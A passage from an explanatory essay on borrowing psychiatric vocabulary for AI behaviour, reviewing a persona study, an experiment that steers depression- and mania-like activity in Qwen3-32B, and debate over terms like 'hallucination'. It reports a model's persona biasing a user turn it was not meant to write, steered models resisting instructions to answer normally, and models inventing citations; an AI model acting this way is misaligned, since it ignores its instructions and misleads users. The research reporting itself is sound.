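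Marks and colleagues also don't know whether the Assistant character fully explains the model's behavior. In one experiment, the network had to continue a user's message in which a coin flip would decide the Assistant's next task. Heads meant answering a question about dice, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Before post-training, the same network typically gave the two outcomes about equal odds. The Assistant's preferences had affected the user's message, which the Assistant wasn't supposed to be writing. Marks and colleagues also think the theory could become less accurate as companies do more post-training.

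If the theory is mostly right, it supports borrowing from psychology more than from brain science. Traits that occur together in people should often occur together in models, which would give a behavioral classification some basis in mechanism. Failures such as the decimal error would need categories with no human counterpart.

In *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) go further and look for something like a disorder inside the model. They start from the network theory of mental disorders, in which symptoms keep each other going. Denny Borsboom, who helped develop the theory, is a co-author. The theory suits language models because it doesn't require a brain or feelings.

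The researchers studied twelve models from three families:

1. They identified internal activity that corresponded to twelve symptoms of depression and mania, such as guilt and grandiosity.
2. They asked each model 30 questions about these symptoms, 50 times over. For each question, the model could see its previous answers to the other 29 but not to that one.
3. For the first 25 rounds, they artificially strengthened one symptom. They then stopped and watched what happened.

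In Qwen3-32B, the model the researchers describe in most detail, strengthening one symptom activated others. Depressive symptoms mainly activated other depressive symptoms, and manic symptoms mainly activated other manic ones. Many of these symptoms stayed active after the researchers stopped strengthening the first. When several symptoms were active, the model was also worse at following an instruction to answer normally than when only one was, even after the researchers adjusted for the strength of the activity. These effects tended to be stronger in larger models.

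Lee and colleagues argue that the models carry out some of the same computations as a disorder. This is harder to accept than their caveat that they don't claim models suffer or have mental disorders in the clinical sense. After the researchers stopped strengthening the symptom, the model still had 29 gloomy answers in its context. A text predictor given text in which a character expresses guilt and hopelessness should continue in the same way, as the persona selection model would also predict. The symptoms may have sustained each other through that text.

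The researchers reply that a preference for consistent text can't explain the resistance to instructions, because text with a single symptom is more consistent than text with several. But a character who feels guilty, worthless and pessimistic is also consistent, perhaps more so than one who feels only guilty. A better test would be to delete the earlier answers and see whether the symptoms return. A model without stored memories starts afresh with every new conversation, whereas a person with depression can't recover just by changing their surroundings.

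### The case against borrowed terms

A patient and an AI model can share a symptom without sharing its cause. Nerantzi (2025), in *“All AIs are Psychopaths”?*, examines the comparison between AI and psychopaths that is popular in newspaper headlines. She accepts that both lack moral emotions such as guilt and compassion but can still pursue goals rationally. But psychopaths are sentient people whose emotions are impaired, while there is no good evidence that AI agents can feel anything. She thinks the comparison is still useful for debates about moral and criminal responsibility, where the shared trait may matter more than its cause. It would be a poor guide to treatment, since whatever helps a psychopath feel compassion has no obvious equivalent for a program that may feel nothing.

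A borrowed word can also suggest the wrong cause, as the dispute over "hallucination" shows. In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there, such as a voice in an empty room. In 2023 the psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard and his colleague Kristoffer Nielbo objected that AI models don't have perceptions, so their false statements can't be hallucinations. They also thought this use of the word could add to the stigma patients already face.

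Some critics prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination", and *Psychopathia Machinalis* uses it too. Patients with certain kinds of memory loss confabulate when they fill the gaps with invented events and believe them. This is a closer match than hallucination because a model also produces a plausible answer where it lacks the facts. But the word implies a damaged memory, and a model that is working normally can invent a citation. Other critics say that models "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speaking without caring whether something is true. That doesn't quite fit Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose default was to say it didn't know.

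Each of these words implies a mechanism, either faulty perception, faulty memory or indifference to the truth. False answers have several causes, so none of the words can be right every time. People will probably keep using "hallucination" because it is now so common, but a plain description such as "cited a paper that does not exist" implies none of these mechanisms.
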